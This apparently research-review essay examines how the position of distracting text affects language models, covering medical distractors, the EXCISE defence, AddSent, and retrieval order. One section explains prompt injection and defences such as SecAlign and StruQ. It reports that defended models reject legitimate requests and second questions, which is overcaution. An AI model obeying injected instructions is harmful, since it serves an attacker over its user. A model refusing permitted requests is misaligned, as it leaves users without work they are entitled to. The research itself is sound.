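On average, the distractor lowers scores by 22.8 points at the end of the passage and 15.2 at the front. Moving it from the end to the front therefore removes about a third of the drop. The 2018 reader, by contrast, did about equally badly before retraining wherever the distractor was placed.

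Reasoning before answering makes Qwen3-8B more accurate at every position and reduces the loss caused by an appended distractor from 29.7 points to 20.5. A distractor at the end still does more harm than one at the front, and the gap between them barely changes, falling from 10.5 points to 9.1.

Adding the distractor also made models 2.4 to 3.6 times as likely to choose the wrong option it was written to suggest. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, this happened mostly on questions where the choice was already close. Among questions they had answered correctly without the distractor, adding it switched the answer to the suggested option in 57 to 78% of the quarter where the choice was closest, but in only 10 to 25% of the quarter where it was most clear-cut.

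### Blocking the last sentence in every question

The researchers also made three models follow the rule of ignoring the last sentence by changing their attention weights. In a transformer, these weights determine how much each word's representation draws on each earlier word. To *block* a sentence, the researchers set the weights on it to zero for all later words, in every layer. The sentence stays in the input, but nothing after it can use it directly.

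The table shows how accuracy changed after blocking either the last sentence of the case description, whatever it was, or the distractor itself. It also includes EXCISE, the defence the paper is named after, which is not given the distractor's location. The figures are averages over Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-Meerkat-8B and both types of distractor.

| Position of the distractor | Last sentence blocked | Distractor blocked | EXCISE |
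|---|---|---|---|
| End | +24.4 | +25.0 | +20.3 |
| Middle | −8.3 | +16.0 | +11.8 |
| Front | −5.7 | +15.2 | +11.7 |

When the distractor was at the end, blocking the last sentence raised scores by 18.6 to 30.9 points, almost as much as blocking the known distractor, which was the last sentence in 97% of questions. When the distractor was elsewhere, blocking the last sentence removed a real part of the case and left the distractor in place, which lowered scores by 4.9 to 9.1 points.

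Both results show that these models use the final sentence, since blocking it would change nothing if they already ignored it. The losses involve ordinary case sentences that the examiners wrote, so the models use real evidence at the end of a passage as well as distractors.

The crude position rule beat EXCISE on the original version of MEDQA-TD for all three models and both types of distractor. Scores from that version alone are therefore as misleading as AddSent scores were for Wang and Bansal's reading-comprehension models.

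The rule also fails on the "confirmation" version of BiasMedQA, an older benchmark in which other researchers added misleading sentences that imitate cognitive biases. This version puts the misleading sentence second in the case, and blocking the last sentence lowered the three models' accuracy by 3.1 to 8.6 points.

### Finding the distractor without using its position

A defence that works wherever the distractor appears has to identify it by something other than its position. EXCISE does this by measuring how much a sentence influences the answer and how poorly the sentence fits the case.

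To measure influence, EXCISE takes the two options that the model rates highest and records the difference m between their scores. It then blocks each sentence in turn and records the new difference, m_i, between the same two options. The influence of sentence i is

a_i = m − m_i.

In an example with invented numbers, "teardrop cells" scores 5 and "smudge cells" scores 4, so m is 1. Blocking the parrot sentence changes the scores to 3 and 4.5, so m_i is −1.5 and the influence is 2.5. EXCISE picks the sentence with the highest influence as its suspect.

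Influence alone is a bad guide, because in a question without a distractor the most influential sentence is often the key clinical finding. Blocking it regardless cost the three models 7.9 to 10.2 points on ordinary questions. EXCISE therefore also compares the sentence with the rest of the case, using the model's *hidden states*, the vectors that represent text inside it. The model reads the sentence alone and the other sentences alone, and c_i measures how similar the two resulting vectors are. The measure of poor fit is

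d_i = −(c_i − mean of the other sentences' c) / (standard deviation of the other sentences' c).

If the other sentences average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10 and the parrot sentence scores 0.05, then d_i is 2.5. EXCISE blocks the suspect sentence only if d_i exceeds a threshold, which was 1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B and 0.5 for Llama-3-Meerkat-8B.

The gains from EXCISE are smaller when the distractor is in the middle or at the front, mainly because the distractor does less damage there. At each position, EXCISE recovered 74 to 81% of what blocking the known distractor would have recovered, and the resulting accuracy differed by at most 3.2 points between positions. The researchers had tuned its settings with the distractor at the end, so they had not selected for this consistency.

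EXCISE intervened on 19 to 30% of questions without a distractor and lowered accuracy on them by 1.5 to 2.1 points. On a second set of professional medical questions, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 4.0 points. It also takes 18 to 20 times as long as a normal answer and needs access to the model's internal states, so it can't be used with models available only through a company's interface.

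Before settling on blocking, the researchers tried switching off a fixed set of attention heads, the components that compute attention weights. They trained this mask on distractors that pointed to wrong options. Averaged over four models, the mask raised accuracy on MEDQA-TD from 40.8 to 58.8. But when they wrote sentences of the same kind that pointed to the *correct* option, it lowered accuracy from 78.5 to 32.9. With the mask, the models avoided whatever option the added sentence suggested instead of ignoring the sentence. Blocking the sentence itself gave accuracies of 64.4 and 65.0 in the two situations, as expected if blocking removes the sentence from consideration.

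This failure arises the same way as a position shortcut. The option suggested by the added sentence was always wrong in the data used to find the mask, just as the last sentence of an AddSent training passage never contains the answer.

### What the hidden states reveal about a distractor

The measure of fit often identifies the distractor even when the model follows it. When adding a distractor changed the model's answer from right to wrong, the distractor was the worst-fitting sentence in 78 to 93% of cases across MEDQA-TD and two other medical benchmarks. On questions without a distractor, the sentence with the most influence on the answer was the worst-fitting one in only 12 to 13% of cases, slightly below the 15% expected by chance.

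Moving the distractor to the middle made little difference. It was still the worst-fitting sentence in 79 to 92% of questions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 70 to 90% for Qwen3-8B. The measure nearly guarantees this result, because the model reads the distractor and the rest of the case separately, and moving the distractor changes neither text.

The model's representations contain the information needed to spot the distractor, but the researchers make the comparison themselves, using vectors from two separate readings. A high score doesn't show that the model makes any such comparison while answering, so it isn't enough to conclude that the model recognizes the sentence as irrelevant and uses it anyway.

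The signal also depends on first subtracting a dominant direction that the vectors for all sentences share, which hides the differences between them. In eight of the eleven models tested, this correction raised the share of distractors ranked worst-fitting from between 1 and 7% to between 37 and 88%. In MedGemma-27B the share stayed between 2 and 17% with or without the correction, and in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct the correction weakened the signal. The result therefore holds often, but it may not extend to every design.

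On the question about blood cells, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct described the parrot as a red herring in its written reasoning, then used it as a clue and chose teardrop cells. With the parrot sentence blocked, it chose smudge cells. This is only one example, but it suggests why telling models to ignore irrelevant details changed accuracy on MEDQA-TD by half a point or less.

Poor fit with the passage is also a weaker criterion than the content rule described earlier, which compares each sentence with the question. A distractor about a relative's illness resembles the rest of a medical case more than a joke does, and the test of fit caught fewer distractors of this kind. Among distractors that EXCISE had already selected by influence, 81 to 86% of the bystander sentences met the threshold for blocking, compared with 92 to 95% of the nonliteral ones. A distractor about the patient could be even harder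 to catch.

### Why the end might be the most harmful place

In MEDQA-TD, the question and options follow the case description, so a distractor appended to the case is the last thing the model reads before them. The harm could come from the distractor being last in the passage, close to the question, or close to where the answer begins. Comparing the three distractor positions can't separate these explanations. Repeating the test with the question before the case would help, because the start of the case would then be next to the question while the end would still be closest to the answer.

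This problem hardly arose for BiDAF, which processes the question and the passage separately before comparing them, so its end-of-passage effects after retraining can't come from the question coming right after the last sentence.

The way the distractors were chosen could also favour the end position. The researchers do not report where they placed each candidate when they tested it on GPT-OSS-120B. They probably placed it at the end, where the finished distractor goes, and the search would then have favoured sentences that are especially effective there.

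For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the chosen distractors lowered accuracy by about 7 to 12 points more than randomly picked candidates did. If moving the distractors to the front removed all of that extra harm, this could account for the entire gap of 7 to 11 points between the two positions. That is unlikely, because the chosen wordings pushed the models towards the wrong option even when the researchers removed the case and left only the distractor, the question and the options. At least some of the extra harm therefore comes from content, and testing randomly picked candidates in both positions would show how much.

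Nonliteral distractors start with "The patient said that" or "The patient joked that", which is natural at the end of a case but may sound odd at the front, before the description has introduced anyone. A model might therefore discount such a sentence there. But the gap between end and front placement is about as large for bystander distractors, whose openings vary more.

Another experiment in *EXCISE* suggests that a distractor's effect depends on more than its closeness to the question. The researchers left the distractor at the end and inserted up to three irrelevant sentences before it. These were distractors from other questions, chosen to share no content words with the options. Inserting three raised accuracy by 3.6 to 6.9 points, even though the original distractor was no further from the question. By comparison, the average model gains 7.6 points when the distractor moves to the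 front.

Competition for attention may be part of the reason. Attention weights add up to 1, so extra sentences can leave less for the distractor, and the researchers found that its share fell by 22 to 32%. Across questions, however, the fall in attention correlated only weakly (0.18 to 0.37) with the fall in the distractor's effect. The inserted sentences also resemble the distractor, and a model may give less weight to all of them when one case contains several odd remarks.

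The amount of attention a sentence receives also doesn't explain the position effect by itself. The researchers blocked whichever sentence received the most attention when the model was about to answer. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised accuracy by about 11 points with the distractor at the end and lowered it by about 5 with the distractor at the front, so the most-attended sentence was often the last one. For Qwen3-8B, it lowered accuracy by about 3 points with the distractor at the end, so the most-attended sentence was usually a different sentence. Yet moving the distractor to the end hurt Qwen3-8B more than it hurt Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

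### Changing the order of answer, distractor and question

Other experiments from 2026 rearrange whole blocks of text. They are relevant to the question of nearness, although their distractors are long extracts or documents rather than single sentences.

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, used nanochat, a family of small language models whose entire pretraining text is public. They gave a version with 1.9 billion parameters a set of 200-word extracts and a question, which always came last. One extract contained the answer. The others came from documents that a search engine had ranked highly for the question but that did not contain the answer.

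| Order of the text | What lies next to the question |
|---|---|
| Answer, distractor, question | Distractor |
| Distractor, answer, question | Answer |
| Distractor, answer, distractor, question | Distractor |

The model did best when the answer extract was next to the question. This agrees with MEDQA-TD, where a distractor did more harm next to the question than further away. But swapping two extracts moves both, so the gain could come from bringing the answer closer or from moving the distractor away. MEDQA-TD moves only the distractor and leaves the other sentences in order.

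The third arrangement gave the worst results. Gu and colleagues found that models did worse with the answer extract in the middle than at the very front, even though the middle is closer to the question. Position within the whole input must therefore matter as well as closeness to the question.

The number of distractors has to stay the same in such comparisons because it also affects accuracy. On questions from Google searches, the model was right 49.2% of the time with the answer extract alone, 44.7% with one distractor between the extract and the question, and 37.8% with four. The first distractor lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, and the next three lowered it by an average of 2.3 points each.

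In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) found a steeper version of this in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They gradually replaced harmless filler with misleading passages. In one setting, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's total performance loss occurred when only the first tenth of the filler had been replaced. They placed the passages in random order, so their result concerns the amount of misleading text, not its position.

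In both MEDQA-TD and the nanochat experiment, the question comes after all the other text. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, also placed distractors after the question. Their benchmark covers eleven datasets, and most of its distractors are longer than 12,000 tokens. The distractors are random documents, unrelated chat histories, and "hard negatives", which look relevant to the question but don't help answer it.

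Chat histories caused the largest drop when they followed the question, because models tended to reply to the last message in the history instead of answering the question. Random documents and hard negatives also lowered performance. One sentence in the paper places these distractors "before the question", but its explanation, that the model loses track of the question while reading a long distractor, makes sense only if the distractor comes after the question. Lee and colleagues recommend putting the question at the end of the input.

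In both of their arrangements the distractor is right beside the question and only the order changes, so closeness to the question can't explain the extra harm. The extra harm fits the idea that text just before the answer has the most influence. But a model that replies to the wrong message has misidentified its task, which is a different error from choosing teardrop cells because of a parrot. The evidence that closeness to the answer explains the MEDQA-TD result is therefore suggestive at best.

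### "Lost in the middle" and short passages

The poor result for an answer between two distractors is an instance of "lost in the middle", the neglect of mid-input information mentioned earlier. Nelson Liu and colleagues named this effect in a 2023 preprint. The effect depends on the position of the useful text, whereas the MEDQA-TD tests move the misleading text.

The pattern is now an old finding, but researchers still account for it when they design experiments. Gao and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that it persists, and shuffled their passages to keep position from affecting their results. The nanochat experiment reproduced the pattern in 2026, though only in one small model.

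On MEDQA-TD, the models scored 50.0 on average with the distractor in the middle and 50.5 with it at the front. These averages don't suggest that models also overlook distractors in the middle, which should make accuracy highest there. Of the nine rows in the table, four are higher in the middle than at the front, by 2 points at most, and three are lower, by 2 to 3 points. With 1,273 questions, the sampling error on a single score is about 1.4 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Putting the distractor at the end lowers accuracy by much more, and the drop appears in every row.

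The middle isn't special here, perhaps because the text is short. A case with its distractor has about 120 words, so little of it is far from either end. Research on "lost in the middle" usually concerns inputs of thousands of words or more, so a position test on one short passage may measure something different from a test on a long collection of documents.

The MEDQA-TD results may also not carry over to the leading models of 2026, because the largest model in the comparison has 27 billion parameters. Larger models are still vulnerable to distractors. With hard negatives before the question, Gemini-2.5-Pro, a leading model of 2025, fell from 77.8 to 48.0 on Lee and colleagues' combined score. Within the Qwen3 family, they found that robustness improved with size but was almost the same at 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. But these results measure how much harm distractors do, and a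 model could suffer less harm overall while still being most vulnerable to distractors at the end.

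## Fine-tuning language models with unwanted text in a fixed place

Developers also fine-tune language models to ignore part of their input. One purpose is to resist *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the model should only process, such as a web page or an email. To create training examples, researchers insert instructions into harmless text. If the instructions always come at the end, their position reliably identifies the text to ignore, as it did with AddSent.

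SecAlign, a published defence, fine-tunes models on examples in which an unrelated instruction is added to the end of the data. An example might ask for a recipe and give the word "omelette" as the data, followed by a question about the origins of yoga. SecAlign trains the model to prefer the recipe to an answer about yoga. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that a large model trained this way lost much of its ability to carry out ordinary tasks with software tools. They concluded that it had learned to ignore instruction-like text at the end of the last message.

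One example comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks. A system message gives the assistant general rules, and the user then asks it to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment. The request is legitimate, but it is the last instruction in the input. A model trained with injected instructions only at the end returned an empty reply. After training with varied placement, it called the tool that reads the file.

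### Changing only the training placement

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues put the injected instruction at the end of the data in 45% of training examples and at the beginning in another 45%. The remaining 10% imitate a completed exchange followed by a new request, which has to come at the end. The "randomized" placement therefore uses two positions, and the end is still slightly more common.

They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with each placement, using the same target answers, which the model itself had written before training. All figures below are percentages.

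| Measure | Before training | End only | Both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, tasks completed | 59.8 | 15.5 | 84.5 |
| WASP (web navigation), tasks completed | 62.2 | 48.6 | 59.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 50.0 | 38.9 | 48.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 67.7 | 59.9 | 67.6 |
| AlpacaEval2, answers preferred to GPT-4's | 44.2 | 43.2 | 44.7 |
| AgentDojo, injected instructions obeyed | 14.7 | 0 | 1.9 |
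| SEP, injected instructions obeyed | 99.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The two trained models differ only in where the unwanted text was placed, so placement caused the 69-point gap on AgentDojo. One model completed 15 tasks and the other 82, a far larger difference than sampling error could explain. Together with the empty reply, this is good evidence that training taught a shortcut based on position.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. Only 44.3 of the 69 points are a recovery of what the model could do before training. The other 24.7 are an improvement on the original model, which Chen and colleagues did not see in other models and cannot fully explain. Their AgentDojo runs also repeat the user's request after the retrieved data, as a reminder of the task. This again puts a genuine request last, so the benchmark may be unusually hard for a model with this shortcut.

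The target answers matter a great deal too. SecAlign originally used answers from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

| Target answers | AgentDojo, end only | AgentDojo, both ends |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 15.5 | 84.5 |
| From text-davinci-003 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

With the older answers, varying the placement gained only 9.3 points. A low AgentDojo score is therefore not enough to diagnose a position shortcut, since poor target answers can produce one even with varied placement. (The two models that scored 15.5 also have identical scores on four other measures. This may be a coincidence, because some of the test sets are small and other scores are close to zero, or a copying error in the published table.)

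### Which instructions the model rejected

A model that never followed a final instruction would fail whenever the input contained only the user's request. About three-quarters of the 805 AlpacaEval2 prompts are inputs of this kind, yet training with injections only at the end lowered the score by just one point. The model evidently still followed a final instruction when no other instruction came before it. This fits the end-loses rule better than the never-last rule, although neither readily explains the 11-point loss on science questions.

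Retrained BiDAF accepted a distractor when it moved to the front, but the end-only SecAlign model still resisted unwanted text that moved. The SEP test tried injected instructions both before and after the data, and counted a failure if any attempt succeeded. The end-only model obeyed them in 4.0% of cases, the same as the model trained on both placements. A security test would therefore have missed the shortcut even if it varied the position of the injected instructions. The model's failure was instead to reject a genuine request at the end.

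One reason may be that an injected instruction at the front of the data still comes after the user's instruction. A model could resist injections in both placements by following only the first instruction it reads, and training on both placements would not penalize that rule either. But the model trained on both placements can't be following the rule strictly. It completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's tasks, in which the user's request comes after the instructions in the system message.

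The model had not learned to ignore only the two ends, either. Chen and colleagues tested it on 11,000 news articles with injected instructions blended into the middle, where its training data had none. The original model followed them in 52.9% of articles, and the trained model followed them in none. In another test, they asked for clearer versions of 804 commands. The original model often carried out the command instead and reworded it correctly only 19.8% of the time, compared with 78.9% for the trained model. Rewording a command requires using its text, so the trained model was not just discarding anything that looked like an instruction. Chen and colleagues did not run either test on the end-only model, so the results don't show how much of this ability came from varying the placement.

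### Harmless questions rejected when they come second

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often defended models reject harmless text. They put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt, asked for both answers and counted a rejection whenever they could not extract an answer. They tested SecAlign and an earlier defence, StruQ, on two small models. The table gives rejection rates for questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

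| Model | Defence | First question rejected | Second question rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The 90% figure highlighted in the abstract is hard to interpret. In the Llama prompts, the second question is in the part of the input reserved for untrusted data, and the defences train the model not to follow instructions there. Rejecting the question may therefore be the intended result of the training, even though the system message asks for both answers. In the Mistral prompts, both questions are in the same instruction, so Mistral's rates are better evidence that position matters.

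Before defensive training, both models rejected at most 4% of MMLU questions. However, Li and colleagues' description of the method indicates that they gave these models one question at a time, so the comparison would change the number of questions given at once as well as the training.

A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues avoids this problem. They gave Mistral 173 sets of five questions before and after StruQ defensive training. The original model answered at a steady rate across all five positions, but the trained model's response rate dropped sharply from the second question onwards. The training had therefore made the model sensitive to position. The model seems to favour the first question over all later ones, because a model that had learned to ignore only the last question would still have answered the second, third and fourth at the usual rate.

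The model could also have skipped the second question because it stopped writing too early. Li and colleagues found that defended Llama models wrote much shorter responses than the originals, even to harmless questions. The defences also train a model to answer one instruction and ignore another, so it may have learned to give one answer and stop. Asking the model to answer the second question first would show whether the problem is the question's position in the input or its answer's position in the output.

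Li and colleagues attribute the late rejections partly to training data in which attacks tend to come late. They did not vary where the attacks appeared, so their results show a position effect after defensive training but not that the placement caused it. The results are therefore not a parallel to the experiments that moved distractors.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, came closer to isolating the effect of position. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to treat the system message as instructions and the user's message as data. In training, the main instruction always came at the start of the system message. At test time, they changed the position numbers the model received for this instruction but not the words. The further these numbers placed the instruction from the start of the input, the less reliably the model treated it as an instruction.

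Adding training examples with other text before the main instruction reduced the problem. The model had therefore learned a shortcut, favouring the beginning of the input, although its training was meant to teach it to recognize who had written each message. Wang and colleagues suspect that the markers between messages are a weaker signal than closeness to the start. They got better results by leaving a gap of 256 or 512 between the position numbers of the system and user messages.

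### The order of retrieved documents

Language models often answer questions using documents retrieved by a search system, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. The system ranks the documents by relevance, so the one with the answer tends to come near the front. A model fine-tuned on documents in this order could learn to rely mainly on the first few.

*KVLink* (2025) reports that Llama-3.2-3B, after fine-tuning on documents in the retriever's order, did much worse when the answer document was further back. The paper concludes that the model "learns" to find answers at the beginning. That may well be right, but language models without such training also lose accuracy when useful text moves from the beginning or end of a long input toward the middle. The drop shows a position effect, but attributing it to the training order requires the same test on a model trained with shuffled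 documents.

In *OpenDecoder*, Mo, Su and colleagues (2026) compared training orders by fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on questions that each came with ten documents in the original, reversed or shuffled order. The table gives F1 on five question sets, with averages calculated from the published scores.

| Training order | NQ | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
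| Original | 35.42 | 52.57 | 20.13 | 20.26 | 22.07 | 30.1 |
| Reversed | 36.39 | 53.68 | 21.47 | 27.91 | 22.99 | 32.5 |
| Shuffled | 37.43 | 54.57 | 24.56 | 28.39 | 23.33 | 33.7 |

Shuffling raised the average score by 3.6 points over the original order. Nearly half of the total gain came from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Shuffling beat a fixed reversed order by only 1.2 points on average, and each condition has one score, so this advantage is much less certain.

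These scores don't show that a position shortcut caused the difference, because Mo and colleagues did not move the answer document at test time. The paper also doesn't make clear which order the test documents were in. If they were in the retriever's order, a bias toward the front should have helped the model trained on that order, yet that model had the lowest scores. If they were shuffled, the same bias would have hurt it. OpenDecoder also feeds each document's relevance score directly into the model's attention calculation, so changing the training order could affect how the model learns to use the relevance scores.

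Other work moves the relevant document but does not compare training orders. *BERAG* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images using twenty retrieved documents. It put the relevant document in five ranges of positions for the same 256 questions. The base model, Qwen2-VL, did poorly when the document was between fifth and twelfth, and two common kinds of fine-tuning did not correct this. The paper's own method ignores document order when it combines predictions, so its scores did not change with the document's position. These results give no evidence that fine-tuning created the position effect.

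The same limit applies to *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025), which examines questions that need several supporting documents. Its fine-tuned models did better with those documents in forward order, although their training data had kept the original order. Their performance varied less between orders when the researchers let them use later words as well as earlier ones to process each word. The architecture may therefore contribute to the effect.

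Some developers shuffle documents during training as a precaution against position bias. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) randomizes document order for this reason, but its description of the training doesn't compare random order with a fixed order.

The clearest control comes from the dense retrievers discussed in the first section, which find documents but don't answer questions. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?*, fine-tuning on evenly spread positions made eight retrievers 56 to 87% less sensitive to position. The reduction held when the researchers repeated the training of two retrievers on resampled data.

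Question-answering models might learn a weaker shortcut from document rank than from AddSent. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found that good retrievers also rank misleading passages highly, with at least one highly distracting passage in the top ten for more than 60% of queries. A model trained on such results would often go wrong by trusting whatever came first, whereas the last sentence of an AddSent passage never held the answer. In their tests with real search results, position made only a marginal difference, and arranging passages to suit a model's preferred positions worked no better than shuffling them.

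## What position tests show about understanding

In many of these experiments, a model changed its answer after someone moved text that had no bearing on the question. It is tempting to conclude that the model did not understand what it read. The argument runs as follows:

1. The distractor has no bearing on the correct answer, wherever it stands.
2. Moving it therefore leaves the evidence for the correct answer unchanged.
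3. A reader that answers from the evidence alone gives the same answer when the evidence is the same.
4. This reader gives different answers, so it does not answer from the evidence alone.

Even if the conclusion holds, the reader could still rely on the evidence for most questions. Inferring "without understanding" from "not from the evidence alone" requires a further premise about what understanding involves. The second and third steps of the argument can also fail.

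### When moving a sentence changes the evidence

One of Jia and Liang's passages opens by saying that Peyton Manning led two teams to multiple Super Bowls, then continues, "He is also the oldest quarterback ever to play in a Super Bowl". The distractor is "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." At the end of the passage, it doesn't change the correct answer. Between the first two sentences, it makes "He" seem to refer to Jeff Dean, so someone asked for the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl could reasonably name him. A changed answer would then show that the reader had followed the pronoun.

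A distractor at the start of the paragraph doesn't cause this problem here, because the next sentence starts with Manning's name. But SQuAD paragraphs come from longer articles, so some presumably open with a pronoun.

Broken references can't explain Wang and Bansal's main result, though. The reader they trained with randomly placed distractors scored 77.45 when the distractor was at the front, so most of the questions were evidently still answerable.

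A misleading topic sentence is a different problem. If a passage opens with Tadakatsu moving to Chicago, people may expect the rest to be about Tadakatsu, which could slow them down or make them less sure. Some hesitation is understandable, but "Chicago" is still wrong because Tesla and 1880 appear in both the question and the evidence sentence.

### Partial reliance on position

The third step concerns a reader that uses nothing but the evidence. Most readers probably mix several cues, and a simple model shows what a changed answer then means. Let c be the evidence sentence's lead over the distractor on content, and b the amount that position adds to that lead. The reader answers correctly when

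c + b > 0.

Suppose b is +3 with the distractor at the end and −3 with it at the front.

| Lead on content (c) | Distractor at the end | Distractor at the front |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8, right | 2, right |
| 1 | 4, right | −2, wrong |
| −5 | −2, wrong | −8, wrong |

Only the middle question reveals the effect of position. Position outweighed content on that question, but content may still have had some weight. The medical results are consistent with this, since distractors changed far more answers when the model's choice had been close.

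If a reader had no discrimination at all, c would be unrelated to which sentence answers the question. Wang and Bansal's reader trained on appended distractors probably had some discrimination, since it still did better than the reader without distractor training when the distractors were at the front.

### How people do on the same questions

If people also failed, the test would reveal little about what models lack. Jia and Liang therefore had three crowdworkers answer each question by copying text from the passage, and took the majority answer. The table compares these results with the average of the published scores for the four BiDAF and Match-LSTM models.

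| | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddSent failures with an answer from the distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 | 27.3% |
| Four readers | 75.6 | 43.4 | 31.3 | 96.6% |

People lost 3.4 points on AddOneSent and 13.1 on AddSent. But the AddSent score uses the worst result from up to five versions of each question, each answered by its own group of crowdworkers. If every group had a 3% chance of making an unrelated mistake, at least one of five groups would make one on 14% of questions, even if the distractor misled nobody. Jia and Liang consider the AddOneSent score more meaningful for this reason.

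People and models differ even more in their errors than in their scores. Multiplying each AddSent drop by the share of failures that came from the distractor shows roughly how often the distractor misled them. This is about 4 questions in 100 for people and about 43 in 100 for the four models. Some of the human errors may not be due to confusion, because a wrong answer picked at random from a six-sentence passage would come from the added sentence about one time in six.

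This is good evidence that people can easily reject the distractors, at least for a majority of three readers with the text in front of them. But these people saw distractors only at the end, so the comparison can't show that people are unaffected by position.

*Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* tests people as well as models on passages with two distractors inserted at random places. The passages come from RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions from English exams for Chinese pupils. Professional annotators judged 98% of 50 sampled questions answerable and got 89.8% right, which matches 44 of 49, compared with 100% on ordinary passages. The researchers read the wrong answers and attributed them to misunderstandings of the original text unrelated to the distractors. On the full test set, BERT's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 25.5%, and that of the strongest model,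 ALBERT, fell from 86.0% to 69.2%. The human sample is too small to split by position, and the human drop of about 10 points is fairly close to ALBERT's 17.

The gap between people and models also depends on how good the distractors are. *SCDE* (2020) uses passages with missing sentences and a list of candidate sentences, including distractors that English teachers wrote. People chose 0.375 distractors per passage on average, and a fine-tuned BERT chose 0.661, less than twice as many. In the AddSent estimate, people and models differ by a factor of about twelve.

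### Irrelevant details at the front of a lesson

Educational psychologists have run something closer to a position test on people in their studies of "seductive details", the interesting but irrelevant material that teachers add to hold students' attention. In an experiment by Harp and Mayer (1998), such details did more harm at the beginning of a passage than at the end. Harp and Mayer think an irrelevant opening gives students the wrong framework for organizing what follows.

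In *An Examination of Potential Mediating Factors on the Seductive Details Effect* (Bryant, 2010), 388 undergraduates read six paragraphs on Freud's stages of psychosexual development. Some also read a paragraph about Freud's life, placed before or after the other six. Students who read it first did worse on a quiz about the stages than those who read it last or not at all.

Bryant's students could presumably follow the text, yet the position of irrelevant material affected their scores. A position effect alone therefore can't prove that a reader lacks understanding. But the parallel with AddSent is loose. The students took the quiz after reading and had to remember the material, whereas a SQuAD reader has the question and the passage together. The biographical paragraph also didn't imitate a quiz question and offer a wrong answer, as AddSent's sentences do.

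The human effect is not very reliable either. Bryant mentions a study of narrated animations in which the position of irrelevant video clips made no difference. Tislar and Steelman (2021), in *Inconsistent seduction*, cite a review of 39 studies on whether irrelevant details harm learning at all. Of these, 11 supported the effect, 13 had mixed results and 15 did not support it. Early experiments often compared a longer text with a shorter one, so students given the longer text may have had more to remember.

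Tislar and Steelman also describe an experiment by Eitel and colleagues in which irrelevant details harmed learning only when learners had not been told the details were irrelevant. But telling the medical language models to ignore irrelevant details changed their accuracy by half a point or less. People seem better able to act on such a warning, though the tasks are very different.

No published experiment seems to have tested people with the same AddSent distractor at the start and at the end of a passage. Such an experiment would be cheap to run and would show how much of the drop in performance from a distractor at the start is specific to models.

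### Passing by another shortcut

A model that gives the same answers wherever the distractor appears has no detectable position shortcut for that distractor, but it may have another shortcut. For example, in the RACE experiments, the researchers trained RoBERTa on ordinary examples plus examples with distractors at random places, then tested it on passages with an added sentence that joined the actual question to the *correct* answer. The table gives accuracy; guessing would score 25%.

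| Passage | Without distractor training | With distractor training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.7 | 82.1 |
| Two distractors added | 62.3 | 88.0 |
| Correct answer added | 95.8 | 19.7 |

The retrained model did better with distractors than without them, which is suspicious because a distractor contains no information about the right answer. The model seems to have learned to reject any option that appears in a sentence phrased like the question. This rule eliminates wrong options when the added sentences are distractors, but it eliminates the right option when the added sentence is true, which would explain a score below chance.

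The rule doesn't depend on position, so the model would probably pass a position test. Wang and Bansal's reader trained with random placement could have learned a similar rule, since they did not test it with added sentences that were true.

Shallow matching can also help without retraining. Majumder, Samant and Durrett (2021), in *Model Agnostic Answer Reranking System for Adversarial Question Answering*, take a model's ten best answers and count how many words from named entities, such as people and places, each answer's sentence shares with the question. They choose the answer whose sentence shares the most, and break ties using the model's own ranking. On questions with an AddSent distractor, this raised BERT's F1 from 40.9 to 61.2 and BiDAF's from 21.4 to 45.4, but it lowered BERT's score on ordinary passages from 89.4 to 80.2.

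In the Tesla passage, the question and the evidence sentence both contain the name "Tesla" but the distractor doesn't, so the rule chooses Prague wherever the distractor appears, without representing who moved or when. If the distractor were "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", both sentences would contain the name. The entity labels Majumder and colleagues use don't cover dates, so the rule would fall back on the original reader, which may well choose Chicago. Majumder and colleagues conclude that AddSent may be too weak a test to show whether more complex defences work as their designers claim.

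### How much of the text a reader needs

Removing part of the input is another way to look for shortcuts. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained models on data in which either the questions or the passages were scrambled so that they carried no information. On SQuAD, QANet scored 79.1 F1 with both intact, 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question. For the question-only version, they placed the answers to all the relevant questions in random order among random words, so the model had spans to choose from but no context.

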